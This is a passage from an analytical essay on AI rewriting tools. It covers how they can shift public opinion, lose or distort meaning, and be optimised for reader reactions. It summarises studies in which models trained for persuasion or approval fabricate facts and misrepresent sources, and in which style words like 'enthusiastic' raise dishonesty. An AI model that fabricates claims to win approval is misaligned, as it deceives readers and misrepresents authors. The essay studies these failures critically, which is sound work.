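The last term has the same effect as adding a person whom everyone follows and who never changes her mind. Tsirtsis and colleagues call this person an "invisible neighbor". Readers do not know they are receiving her opinion, because it reaches them inside their friends' posts.

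For example, suppose everyone starts at 0.4, slightly against some proposal. The rewriter pulls towards 0.8 with m = 0.9, and people give their original opinion a weight of 0.1. The first edit moves a post from 0.4 to 0.44, which an author could easily overlook, and no later edit is larger. The average opinion is 0.436 after one round, 0.465 after two and 0.489 after three. It settles at 0.589, so a population that was slightly against the proposal is now slightly in favour.

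When everyone is equally stubborn and attention is evenly distributed, the final shift in average opinion is

(1 − λ) / (1 − m(1 − λ)) × the average one-off bias

where the one-off bias is the shift from editing everybody's original opinion once. In the example, the factor is 4.7 and the one-off bias is 0.04. The result depends heavily on stubbornness. If people gave their original opinion a weight of 0.5, the factor would be 0.9, and the average would end up less than 0.04 from where it started.

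Errors in random directions mostly cancel out. If someone follows 100 people and a rewriter shifts each post by 0.04, up or down at random, the average error in what she reads is about 0.004. If every shift is upwards, the average error is still 0.04, however many people she follows.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated the process on a real Twitter network of about 81,000 users. They estimated f for each topic from Gemma's actual edits and had only some users' posts rewritten. On abortion, users were opposed on average at the start, but the average became more favourable as more of them used the rewriter. When 60% used it, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. Networks from Facebook and Google Plus gave similar results.

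The 8.9 figure is a maximum over many settings, and it probably describes very persuadable people. In the simple version of the model, the factor is always below (1 − λ)/λ, where λ is the weight people give their original opinions, so it can reach 8.9 only if λ is about 0.1 or less. The simulations also leave out news events and traditional media, and they assign opinions at random, whereas real friends often agree with each other. Dong-Ilbo's *예수 없었다” 썼더니 “실존했다”…내 글 뒤집은 AI* (2026) has a headline about a reversal, but it points out that the study shows a possible shift in public opinion, not one that has happened.

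The model may understate the problem, because in it the rewriter changes what an author's followers read but doesn't directly affect the author. An experiment published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 found that a language model's writing suggestions can shift people's views even when they ignore the suggestions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell University, says few people realise this is happening.

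The example also shows a weakness in checking rewrites one at a time. If a builder rejects any rewrite that moves the stance by more than 0.05, every edit in the example still passes, and each would also pass a careful author's reading. Finding the error requires comparing thousands of rewrites with their sources and checking the average β, including its sign. A company that runs a rewriter can do this, but an author with only one post can't, even if she knows exactly what she meant.

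### Newer models and a withdrawn feature

Most of the models in the study are small, and all except gpt-5.6-luna have openly available weights. Leading commercial models may behave differently, and the study's figures suggest that they would reverse fewer posts. Four of the nine models, gpt-5.6-luna, gpt-oss-20b and the two Qwen models, reason in writing before they answer. They reversed 15 to 29% of the sceptical climate tweets, compared with 37 to 57% for the other five. The gap was similar for feminism. Perhaps a model that first works out what a tweet is claiming is less likely to miss sarcasm, though the two groups also differ in other ways.

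The pattern does not hold for every topic. On gun control, gpt-oss-20b reversed 37% of the arguments against it, more than any other model. Model size does not reliably predict reversals either. The larger Llama model reversed fewer climate and feminism tweets than the smaller one, but the larger Qwen model reversed more. Even if a model reversed fewer posts, it might not drift less.

A platform's instructions to its model also matter. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated "Explain this post", a feature on X in which the model Grok adds context to a post. They used 39 posts for abortion rights and 39 against, and collected 1,170 claims. Grok supported the posts against abortion rights more often, by an estimated 24 percentage points. They removed X's four guidelines one at a time. Without the one that asked for "challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", the difference was no longer statistically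 significant. The feature explains posts rather than rewriting them, but a rewriter also follows instructions that its users usually can't see.

LinkedIn's tool for improving posts was one of the products that prompted the study, although the experiments used other instructions and did not test the tool. LinkedIn has since withdrawn it. Engadget's *LinkedIn is testing a 'seems like AI slop' reporting tool* describes the removal as part of a campaign against low-quality AI content, so LinkedIn apparently did not withdraw the tool for changing people's opinions. Hutchinson (2026) reported on the replacement in September in *LinkedIn ditches post enhancement, launches Post Proofreader*. LinkedIn's product chief, Hari Srinivasan, promised that the new tool "proofreads your words, but does not change your voice".

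A proofreader has less freedom to change a post's meaning than a tool that improves the post, because it should leave most sentences as they are. But the promise covers only voice, and Claude-haiku swapped a student's perks and cons in what was supposed to be a grammar edit. Social Media Today reports that Srinivasan also said people run their posts through AI because it makes them feel more confident. Someone who trusts the tool's wording more than her own may not look closely at what it changed.

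## Rewriting to produce a reaction in the reader

People who polish a post or an email usually want something from its readers, such as agreement, a quick answer or a like. A builder could therefore observe readers instead of comparing texts. Let R(y) be the readers' reaction to a text y. The builder could require R(y) = R(x), so that the rewrite affects readers exactly as the source did. This is a theory of meaning, because R replaces M. Alternatively, the builder could make R(y) as favourable as possible, so that more people buy, vote or click. This is a target for persuasion, in which R replaces the style score S and nothing replaces M.

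### The same effect on a new reader

The best-known attempt to require R(y) = R(x) comes from Bible translation. In *Toward a Science of Translating*, the American linguist Eugene Nida (1964) distinguished *formal equivalence*, which keeps as close as possible to the structure and wording of the original, from *dynamic equivalence*, which aims to give new readers the same relationship to the message that the first readers had. For example, Paul tells the Christians in Rome to greet one another with a holy kiss. A formal translation keeps the kiss and explains in a footnote that this was a customary greeting. Nida cited J. B. Phillips's version, "give one another a hearty handshake all around", as a dynamic translation.

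According to Munday (2016), in *Introducing Translation Studies*, Nida judged a translation by whether it made sense, conveyed the spirit and manner of the original, and sounded natural, in addition to its effect on the reader. When content and form conflicted, he gave meaning priority over style. He also wrote that a translation must reflect the meaning and intent of the source, not just give a similar message. His principle therefore does not replace M, because a translator who follows it already has to know what the source means.

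One objection is that nobody knows what effect the original had. Matthew Arnold made this point about Homer in the nineteenth century, writing that "the Greeks are dead" and that no one can tell a translator how the *Iliad* affected them. Arnold proposed asking scholars who know Greek and appreciate poetry whether the translation affects them as the original does. Bible Research, a website that publishes criticism of Nida's method, points out that Nida listed Arnold as a supporter. Nida had taken a quotation from a secondary source, which attributed to Arnold the principle that Arnold rejected.

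Readers also differ. Munday reports that the translation scholars van den Broeck and Larose considered equal effect impossible, and asks how anyone would measure the effect, and on whom. Nida gave an example from the Gospels, where the disciples spread branches on the road as Jesus rides into Jerusalem. In many parts of West Africa, people clear the path for a chief, and throwing a branch in his way is a serious insult. To give these readers the same reaction as the first readers, a translator would have to make the disciples sweep the road, which would change the events in the text. Nida accepted that translators cannot remove such differences, and recommended footnotes.

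Two texts can also have the same effect on a reader while describing different events. Munday mentions Arabic translations of *Harry Potter* in which a girl waves and says goodbye to Harry instead of kissing him on the cheek. Both versions may give readers the same impression of mild affection, but leave them with different beliefs about whether she kissed him. "The committee did not approve the budget until Tuesday" and "The committee lost the receipts" might annoy a taxpayer equally. We could repair the definition by counting the reader's beliefs about what happened as part of the reaction, but then we would have to decide which beliefs a rewrite must preserve, which is the question of what belongs to the content.

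*Towards a Better General Theory of Equivalent Effect* (1996) recounts that Peter Newmark objected to the principle and accused Nida of being too considerate to readers at the author's expense. Newmark wanted translators of expressive texts to stay faithful even if some readers couldn't follow. Nichols (2022) argues that defining equivalence by readers' reactions blurs the difference between translating a text and communicating with people.

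These objections weaken the case for equal effect as a definition more than as advice. A translator who asks how an idiom will strike new readers makes fewer mistakes than one who translates it word for word, even if the effect is never exactly the same as it was on the original readers. The translator who writes the blog Translationista mostly sides with Nida's opponents, but she objected when one of them, Lawrence Venuti, rejected the whole principle because one of Nida's examples was flawed.

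### Why a polished text should have a different effect

Polishing avoids some of the translator's difficulties. The draft and the rewrite are in the same language and meant for the same readers. Most of those readers are alive, so a builder can show the draft to half of a group of them and the rewrite to the other half, then compare their reactions.

But the user wants some of the reader's reactions to change. Suppose a manager's email is so badly organised that people read it three times before they find the deadline, and are annoyed by then. A version with the same effect would also take three readings and annoy them just as much, and an unchanged copy would again pass perfectly. The manager wants people to understand sooner and be less annoyed, while believing the same things about the deadline.

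The builder could split the reaction into B(y), what readers think the text claims, and E(y), everything else, including their effort and mood. The rewriter would then have to keep B(y) = B(x) while improving E(y). This is closer to what the manager wants, but the two parts are hard to separate. If the original email is blunt, readers may infer from their discomfort that the matter is urgent. If they read a friendlier version with the same deadline, they might treat the deadline as flexible.

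Some authors also want B to change. The columnist in the first section would be glad if the rewrite made readers notice her reproach.

Commercial measures of success usually count a sale, a vote or a like the same whether the reader responded to better wording or to a claim that the source doesn't contain.

### Sales pitches, speeches and posts

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models on such outcomes. The models rewrote a source text for an audience: a product description from Amazon became a sales pitch, a candidate's biography became a campaign speech, and a news article became a social media post. For each task, they used 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing. They instructed the models to be persuasive but stay true to the source. They use "Moloch's Bargain" to mean competitive success that comes with a loss of alignment.

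Training worked as follows:

1. The model wrote two versions of the same source text, each preceded by some reasoning.
2. Twenty simulated readers compared the versions. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini played all of them, with a short biography for each. The published examples are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*.
3. Each reader wrote down some thoughts and then chose one version to buy, vote for or like.
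4. In *rejection fine-tuning*, the model trained on the version that the majority preferred, and El and Zou discarded the other.
5. In *text feedback*, the model also learned to predict what each reader had written about the two versions.

If a is the source text, m₁ and m₂ are the two versions, m* is the winner and tᵢ is what reader i wrote, the two training losses are

L_RFT = −E log p(m* | a)

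L_TFB = L_RFT − λ · E Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂)

where p is the probability the model assigns and λ, which El and Zou set to 1, is the weight of the readers' comments. Neither loss contains a term for the difference between m* and a. Only the readers could penalise an invented claim, and their published instructions mention the two versions but not the source.

El and Zou trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and compared each with its untrained version. The table shows how many percentage points above 50% each trained model's win rate was in head-to-head comparisons, and the percentage of outputs that GPT-4o flagged for each problem.

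| | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, rejection | Qwen, feedback | Llama, untrained | Llama, rejection | Llama, feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales: gain | | +0.08 | +0.52 | | +6.26 | +5.93 |
| Misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections: gain | | +2.41 | +3.04 | | +4.16 | +4.87 |
| Disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Populist language | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
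| Social media: gain | | +5.44 | +7.51 | | +2.82 | +2.43 |
| Disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Unsafe encouragement | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Most of the problems became more common. In one example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention the material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch described the case as "made from high-quality materials", and after text feedback, as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description never mentions silicone. In another, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, but the post written after text feedback gave 80.

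### How much the models misrepresented

The relative increases in the abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* sound larger than the absolute ones. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 57%, but that was an increase from 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15, and Qwen gained hardly any buyers.

The abstract also pairs gains and harms from different runs. It reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the run that gained 6.3 points had a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation. The 14.0% rise came from the run that gained 5.9 points. For elections, the gain comes from Llama and the harms from Qwen. The social media figures come from a single run, including the 189% rise in disinformation, the largest increase of all.

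The disinformation measure is narrower than its name, because GPT-4o only had to decide whether the output introduced any number that was not in the source. That catches the 80 deaths but would miss the silicone, and it would also flag a correct figure that the model remembered. For misrepresentation, GPT-4o had to decide whether a pitch recommends, justifies or minimises conduct that would count as unfair or deceptive, which is an odd way to test whether the pitch itself is deceptive. El and Zou compared GPT-4o's answers with human judgments on 20 examples per question. The answers matched the human judgments on 18 of 20 examples for four of the questions and on 16 for unsafe encouragement. This is reassuring about clear cases, but 20 examples are too few to show whether GPT-4o wrongly flags one honest text in a hundred, and some of the rates in the table are about that low.

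El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described by age, sex, income, education level and place of residence instead of a biography. The models again won more comparisons, but the harms were less consistent. Misrepresentation and populist language rose in all four runs. Disinformation in speeches did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The untrained models' rates also differed between the two experiments (Llama invented numbers in 7.8% of its posts in one and 5.9% in the other), so some of the smaller changes may be due to chance.

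A simulated audience may also have different tastes from a human one. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) defends this kind of simulation but lists bias and sycophancy (a tendency to agree and flatter) among its unsolved problems. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) reports that models can predict the results of many social experiments but have blind spots about gender, ethnicity and social norms. El and Zou concede that a simulated reader might prefer texts in its own style, and that real people could use outside knowledge to mark down made-up claims.

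To test this, they showed people 49 pairs of Llama's product pitches, and people chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), very close to the simulated result. The significance test treats the 925 choices as independent, but they came from only 38 people, so the true uncertainty is larger.

The human test shows that people liked the new pitches, but it doesn't show that they liked the false claims, because GPT-4o flagged only 2.6% of this model's pitches and we would expect about one among the 49. In the simulation, the win rate rose by 5.9 points, and flagged pitches would have added only about 1.3 points even if they had won every comparison. Most of the gain must come from livelier wording or from exaggeration too mild for GPT-4o to flag, so the flagged claims look more like a by-product of the training than the reason it worked.

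### How selection favours a false claim

Even so, selection by readers can make a rare false claim common. Suppose that a fraction p of a model's pitches contains an invented benefit, and that such a pitch beats an honest one with probability w. If the model writes two pitches per product and learns to write like the winners, the new fraction is

p′ = p² + 2w · p(1 − p)

The first term covers pairs in which both pitches contain the invention, and the second covers pairs in which only one does and it wins. With p = 0.02 and w = 0.7, the fraction is 0.028 after one round, 0.10 after five, and 0.41 after ten. The fraction grows if readers prefer the false claim slightly more often than the true one and can't tell which is which. This can happen even if nobody wants the model to lie and the model has no intention to deceive.

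If w is one half, the fraction stays the same, and if w is lower, it falls towards zero. Perhaps w was below one half for Llama's posts, which contained fewer invented numbers after training. Optimising for a reaction therefore distorts the content only where a false or stronger claim pleases readers more than the true one, which seems likely in advertising and politics. El and Zou did not report how often flagged texts beat unflagged ones, so w is unknown for their models.

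Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, provide evidence of this kind from a different setting. Their study isn't a replication of El and Zou's, but it tests the same worry with a clearer standard of truth. A model plays the prosecutor in historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, and another model plays a juror. The prosecutor receives a fixed list of evidence, so a claim that isn't on the list counts as fabricated. After three exchanges, the reward is

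r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 · r_f

where μ₀ and μ₃ are the juror's probability of conviction before and after, and r_f is a score for using the right format.

When a juror's probability started at 10%, Qwen3-4B raised it by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 after 100 training steps. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Training against a juror who started at 50% produced fewer fabrications, so readers who are harder to convince may lead the model to fabricate more. The trained models also fabricated more when selling a house or giving nutrition advice, although they had trained only on trials.

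Wei and colleagues then examined 8,800 trials to see which of 42 strategies were associated with a higher final probability of conviction, adjusting for the strength of each case and for the model and prompt. False information and misrepresentation were among the strategies most strongly associated with success, but so were some honest ones, such as logical argument. A reward for changing the juror's mind doesn't distinguish between honest and dishonest strategies. These results are correlations, and the juror was a model rather than a human. The same model also identified the strategies, so it could have had the same blind spot in both roles.

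The training also made the prosecutor models worse at recognising fabrications, which Wei and colleagues tested by asking them whether particular fabricated claims were true. This happened even though the fabrications became more obvious later in training, in that any given version of the model could identify them more easily. A builder therefore can't assume that a rewriter trained on reactions can check its own work. The best results came from combining guidance about honest strategies with a penalty for dishonest ones, an approach the next section considers for rewriters.

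*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine et al., 2026) describes experiments in which participants rated a chatbot that argued for a conspiracy theory as more informative and more collaborative than one that argued against it. They also reported more trust in AI afterwards. A system trained on these ratings would have learned to promote conspiracies. But the conversations against conspiracies produced more of the large changes in belief, and later corrections undid the effect of the false arguments, so people's approval was a worse guide to the truth than their eventual beliefs.

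Even the author's approval can be misleading. In Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment, heavy users of AI were not significantly less satisfied with essays that didn't sound like them.

### What a model does when asked for enthusiasm

A user can cause a similar problem without any training, by asking for "enthusiastic" or "witty" text. These words describe a style largely by the reaction it should produce. In *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025) looked for words that change a model's output in ways people don't expect.

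Testing every pair of words on real outputs would take too long, so they first estimated how the model interprets each word:

1. They asked the model for, say, an enthusiastic article about cats, and kept the output o_w. They also took the plain request for an article about cats, x₀.
2. They calculated how the embedding of the plain request would have to change to make the enthusiastic output more likely. This is the gradient e(w) = ∇ log p(o_w | x₀), taken with respect to that embedding, and they averaged it over 100 requests.
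3. They compared the results for different words. If "enthusiastic" and "dishonest" give nearly the same direction, the two words have similar effects on the model.
4. They asked people whether they would expect a request for one quality to produce more of the other. Three people judged each pair, and a pair counted only if all three agreed.
5. Where the model and the people disagreed, they generated texts with and without the word on 100 requests. GPT-4 then judged whether the word had produced the unexpected quality.

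When the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was told to write enthusiastically, GPT-4 judged the result more dishonest than the plain version in 97% of cases. A little more exaggeration than in the plain version would be enough for that judgment, so these texts didn't necessarily contain false statements, but some did. An enthusiastic article about the James Webb Space Telescope listed the discovery of water vapour in the atmosphere of Mars, as a possible sign of life, among the telescope's latest "mind-boggling" findings. An enthusiastic report on electric cars introduced its sales statistics with "The Numbers Don't Lie!"

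Other words had similar side effects. Asking Llama 3 for humour made its texts more inaccurate in every comparison, and asking for playfulness made them more harmful in 95%. When Mistral 7B edited its own answers to ethical questions to make them witty, they became more harassing in 78% of cases. This result is the closest to polishing, although the model was told to make the answers as witty as possible.

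For word pairs that the method selected with the help of human judgments, the unexpected quality appeared in 80% of Llama 3's comparisons when it wrote new texts and in 86% when it edited. For randomly chosen pairs that people also considered unexpected, the figures were 48% and 43%. Those are close to the 50% expected by chance, because two texts nearly always differ slightly in any given quality. The high rates therefore apply to pairs that Jones and colleagues searched for, and they don't show how often style words have unexpected effects in general. GPT-4's judgments seem fairly reliable, since they matched the human verdict in 97% of cases where three people agreed.

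Both models are small and date from around 2024, and newer ones may separate enthusiasm from exaggeration better. But users don't write down what they expect a style word to mean. A user who asks for enthusiasm assumes the facts will stay the same, while the model has learned the word from texts in which enthusiasm and exaggeration probably often occur together. Jones and colleagues suggest replacing words that have bad side effects, for example by asking for "energetic" text instead of "enthusiastic" text. Tsirtsis and colleagues' request for "more engaging" posts carries the same risk of exaggeration.

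### Asking readers what the text claims

The failures above come mostly from measuring whether readers like or accept a text. A builder can instead ask readers what the text claims. If asked what the watch case is made of, someone who reads the pitch will answer "silicone" whether she loves the pitch or distrusts it. Someone who reads the original description will answer that the material isn't given. Comparing the two answers reveals that the rewrite invented the material, even if the pitch is made more charming.

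This is the best argument for keeping readers in the definition of M. Approval rises when a false claim pleases people, but their answers to questions about the text change whenever the claim changes. Belief is a less useful measure because readers can understand a claim and still reject it. The juror's probability of conviction in Wei and colleagues' trials measures persuasion, whereas a question such as "Which witnesses did the prosecutor mention?" would have measured content.

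To test a rewrite, the builder could have one group read the source and another read the rewrite, ask both groups the same questions about what the text says, and compare their answers. If 30% of the first group think that the committee sentence criticises the committee, and 70% of the second group do, the rewrite has added criticism for many readers. The builder doesn't have to decide who reads the sentence correctly, so the stable disagreements that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found are no longer an obstacle. A third group that reads neither text would show how many people can guess the answers from what they already know.

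Speed and annoyance can be measured separately, and the rewriter can try to improve both. This would finally give the manager what she wants, because the content test requires only that the answers stay the same and lets the rest of the reader's reaction change.

The author can also take the test, without having to define content, by answering questions about what she meant. The secretary in the first section would answer that the committee still hasn't approved the budget, while her readers would answer that it has. Comparing only the readers of the source with the readers of the rewrite would leave her mistake in place, but comparing either group's answers with hers would reveal it. The same comparison would show that the columnist's readers had missed her reproach.

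The method is expensive for a single email because a reliable test of a subtle change needs hundreds of readers. With only 50 people in each group, chance alone can easily produce a difference of 20 percentage points on one question. A company could run such tests on a sample of its rewriter's output, or train a model to predict readers' answers, though the model's mistakes would then affect the results.

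Somebody also has to choose the questions, as with the automatic question-and-answer tests discussed earlier. Asking people to list everything the text claims or suggests makes this choice less important, but then someone has to compare the lists. A rewriter that trains on a fixed set of questions can learn to state the tested facts clearly while changing the rest, though new questions for each text would make that harder. This measure at least doesn't reward a rewriter for changing a fact that readers will have to report, whereas rewarding it for readers' approval does so whenever they prefer the false version.

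## Rewriters trained to keep the content, and who judges that they did

Asking readers what a text claims works as a check, but it is too slow for training, which requires scoring many thousands of rewrites. Developers who want a rewriter to keep the content therefore train it on automatic scores. They often use similar scores to show that the training worked, so a good result may only mean that the rewriter learned to score well.

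### A pass mark for meaning

In *RewriteLM*, Shu, Luo and colleagues (2024) trained a version of Google's language model PaLM 2 to rewrite whole passages. It first learned from about 24,000 examples, three quarters of them Wikipedia edits. For the reinforcement learning that followed, they used a rule instead of human raters to select pairs of good and bad rewrites of the same text. A rewrite counted as good if it changed enough words and if an entailment model gave the original and the rewrite a score of at least 0.7 in each direction. Rewrites that were meant to shorten or expand a text also had to meet length limits. They then trained a reward model to score the good rewrites above the bad ones.

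The requirement to change enough words rules out an unchanged copy of the source, which would pass any entailment test. As printed, it requires an edit distance of 1.2 times the length of the source, but the human rewrites in the paper's benchmark average 0.71, so the 1.2 may be a misprint.

Five language experts rated how well 80 rewrites preserved the content, on a scale from 0 to 2. The model's rewrites averaged 1.78 before reinforcement learning and 1.84 after it, while rewrites by people averaged 1.95. Under the rating guidelines, a rewrite could lose "one or two elements of the meaning" and still get full marks. Rewrite B of the committee sentence, which drops the hint of delay, could therefore get a perfect score.

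One of the paper's illustrations contains a larger change. The source puts chocolate in the "fat and sugars group". The simplified version lists five food groups. The list includes fruits, which the source doesn't mention, and leaves out fats and sugars. The simplified version then calls chocolate "a fat and sugar food", so chocolate no longer belongs to any group on the list.

### Three separate rewards

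*Dr Genré* replaces the single pass mark with separate rewards for agreement with the instruction, coherence and conciseness. The training has five steps:

1. A small version of PaLM 2 learns from examples of three tasks: correcting facts, changing style, and revising emails at a user's request.
2. It writes ten versions for each request. A larger version of PaLM 2 rates them for agreement and for coherence.
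3. For each of these two qualities, a reward model r trains on the best version y⁺ and the worst version y⁻. It minimises −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This loss is small when the reward model scores the better version well above the worse one.
4. A formula computes conciseness from the edit ratio, which is the word-level edit distance divided by the length of the original.
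5. Reinforcement learning maximises the weighted sum of the three rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the model of step 1.

The weights differ by task, and the researchers chose them by experiment:

| Task | Agreement | Coherence | Conciseness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correcting facts | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Changing style | 33% | 44% | 22% |
| Revising emails | 56% | 31% | 12.5% |

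The paper doesn't define any of these rewards as preserving meaning. The agreement reward protects the content only to the extent that its judge treats keeping the content as part of the instruction. The coherence judge receives the rewrite without the source, so a rewrite that contradicts the source can get full marks as long as it doesn't contradict itself. The conciseness reward limits how many words change, regardless of what they mean.

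A test on stylistic requests shows the effect. The table includes a rewriter trained with a single pass/fail reward like RewriteLM's. A second model, Gemini 1.5 Ultra, scored agreement, and an entailment model scored entailment in both directions.

| Rewriter | Agreement | Source entails rewrite | Rewrite entails source | Edit ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting with a few examples | 0.824 | 0.879 | 0.842 | 0.117 |
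| Trained on examples only | 0.916 | 0.891 | 0.872 | 0.108 |
| Pass/fail reward | 0.904 | 0.926 | 0.883 | 0.250 |
| Three rewards, same weights for all tasks | 0.943 | 0.917 | 0.859 | 0.120 |
| Three rewards, weights set by task | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.868 | 0.154 |

Each method does best on what its reward measures. The full version of Dr Genré follows instructions best, but reinforcement learning barely changed its entailment scores. Training with the pass/fail reward, which includes entailment, gives the highest entailment scores in both directions but also much longer outputs (181 words on average, compared with 101).

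Separate rewards are still useful because the goals can conflict. In the fact-correction task, one baseline pasted each correction into the text and changed nothing else. It had the smallest edit ratio and the best agreement (0.924), but its coherence was only 0.412 because other sentences still relied on the old facts. Dr Genré scored 0.640 for coherence and 0.788 for agreement. A rewriter that must change one claim sometimes has to change others to match.

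The paper's examples of successful rewrites contain small changes in content. In a text about an Asian summit, the United States "announced that it would provide" $113 million for infrastructure. The rewrite says it "provided" the money, a change the instruction hadn't asked for. In another example, the source explains that the complexity of modern aircraft led to a genre of detailed flight simulators called study sims. The rewrite puts the definition first, as instructed, but drops "This led to", so it no longer explains why the genre exists. According to the paper, this rewrite retains all relevant information. Both rewrites are coherent and each loss involves only a few words, so the rewards do little to discourage such losses.

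### A penalty for lost meaning

Parkar, Marimuthu and colleagues (2026), in *RLDE*, put a penalty for lost meaning directly into the reward. Their system improves essays in small steps. At each step it leaves a sentence alone, inserts words, or deletes or replaces up to five tokens. The reward for an edit is

R = 0.40·Δread + 0.35·Δfluency + 0.25·Δgrammar − 2.0·max(0, 0.85 − s) − 1.5·max(0, 0.80 − ℓ)

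The first three terms are improvements in readability, fluency (how well the language model GPT-2 predicts the paragraph) and grammar. The variable s is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the paragraph before and after the edit, and ℓ is the paragraph's new length divided by its old length. The penalties apply only when s falls below 0.85 or ℓ falls below 0.80.

A system that pursues readability needs some such limit. The readability measure here is Flesch Reading Ease, which rises as sentences and words get shorter:

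206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

"The committee did not approve the budget until Tuesday" scores 56.7 on the Flesch Reading Ease scale, where higher scores mean easier text. Deleting "until Tuesday" raises the score to 66.8, but readers will now think the committee never approved the budget.

Without the semantic penalty, the system cut texts to 0.55 of their original length, and measured retention of meaning was 0.62. With the full reward, texts kept 0.97 of their length and retention was 0.93, but the gain in readability shrank from 14.2 points to 10.1. The penalties prevented wholesale deletion, though it is unclear whether the length penalty was still active when the semantic penalty was removed.

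These penalties may not prevent a small deletion that matters. Deleting "until Tuesday" from a paragraph of ordinary length would not trigger the length penalty, and the embedding would probably stay close enough to avoid the semantic penalty. The formula also compares each version with the one just before it, so five edits in a row could each keep a similarity of 0.86 and incur no penalty while the text moved much further from the original draft. One edit can delete at most five tokens, so the length penalty as printed could apply only to paragraphs of fewer than 25 tokens, but the test essays average about 65 tokens per paragraph. Perhaps the program actually compares each version with the original draft, or perhaps the length penalty rarely applied and nearly all the penalties were semantic.

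The retention figures come from an embedding model, and the penalty uses the same kind of score, which makes the evaluation circular. The abstract describes a cosine similarity of 0.93 as preserving 93% of the semantic information, but cosine similarity is not a percentage of content. Parkar and colleagues recognise circularity as a general problem and treat such figures as a check on training, not as proof of quality.

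For independent evidence, three language specialists rated 200 paragraphs in four versions on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Version | Embedding similarity | Human rating of meaning preservation | Unnecessary edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 1.00 | 5.0 | – |
| GECToR, a grammar corrector | 0.96 | 4.8 | 18.5% |
| GPT-4 (2023 version) | 0.95 | 4.5 | 22.1% |
| RLDE | 0.93 | 4.9 | 12.4% |

These ratings support RLDE but undermine the similarity measure it was trained on. RLDE has the lowest similarity of the three systems and the highest human rating. The similarity scores come from a larger set of paragraphs, and the differences are small, but the specialists clearly judged something that the embeddings don't capture. The specialists did not rate the version without the penalty, so there is no human rating to compare with the 0.62.

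The specialists hadn't written the essays either. Most came from people learning English, whose sentences may not say exactly what they meant. One of the paper's examples changes "very extremely bad" to "poor". The system received a positive reward for both edits involved, and a rater could reasonably accept them as corrections of clumsy English, but the learner may have wanted to condemn the report much more strongly than "poor" does.

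### Why no penalty weight selects the faithful rewrite

Suppose that a builder rewards a text with r − k·d, where r is a score from readers, d is the measured change in content, and k is the weight of the penalty. The numbers below are invented:

| Text | r | d | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged copy | 0.50 | 0 | **0.50** → loses | 0.50 | **0.50** | **0.50** |
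| Faithful rewrite | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Exaggeration | 0.90 | 0.10 | **0.80** | **0.60** | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The highest reward in each column is in bold, except at k = 1, where the copy's 0.50 is lower than the exaggeration's 0.80. The faithful rewrite beats the copy only if 0.60 − 0.05k > 0.50, or k < 2, and beats the exaggeration only if 0.60 − 0.05k > 0.90 − 0.10k, or k > 6. No weight k satisfies both conditions. The rewriter exaggerates when k is below 4 and copies when k is above 4.

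In the first section's example, raising the weight failed because the measure ranked a contradiction as closer to the source than a faithful rewrite. Here the measure ranks all three texts correctly, but raising the weight still fails because the exaggeration increases reader approval a lot and the measured change only a little. The measure therefore has to get the sizes of the changes right as well as their order.

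A measure based on what the texts claim could fix this. Suppose the builder compares readers' answers to questions about the text, or tests whether the original and the rewrite entail each other, and the exaggeration's d rises to 0.30 while the faithful rewrite's stays at 0.05. Any k between 1.2 and 2 then selects the faithful rewrite. A measure that ignored harmless rewording would also work. If the faithful rewrite's d fell to 0.01 and the exaggeration's stayed at 0.10, any k between about 3.3 and 10 would select the faithful rewrite.

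The builder could also keep the old measure and reject every text with d above 0.07. The faithful rewrite would then win, because the limit excludes the exaggeration and readers prefer the rewrite to the copy. RLDE's thresholds work somewhat like this. But a fixed limit fails when a faithful rewrite that changes a lot of the wording is further from the source than a light edit with a wrong date. Pauli and colleagues built their test set around this situation.

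### A language model as the judge

A builder could ask a capable language model whether two texts say the same thing, instead of designing a measure. On some tests, such models already agree with human raters much better than similarity scores do. A broader argument for relying on them comes from a debate about whether human values are hard to specify.

Older thought experiments about AI often featured a machine that pursues a flawed objective exactly. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, imagined a man who wants a genie to save his mother from a burning building and wishes for her to be further from its centre. The genie can grant this wish by throwing her out. Distance from the building is a poor measure of everything the son cares about, and distance between embeddings is a similarly poor measure of whether a rewrite keeps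 everything its author wants to keep.

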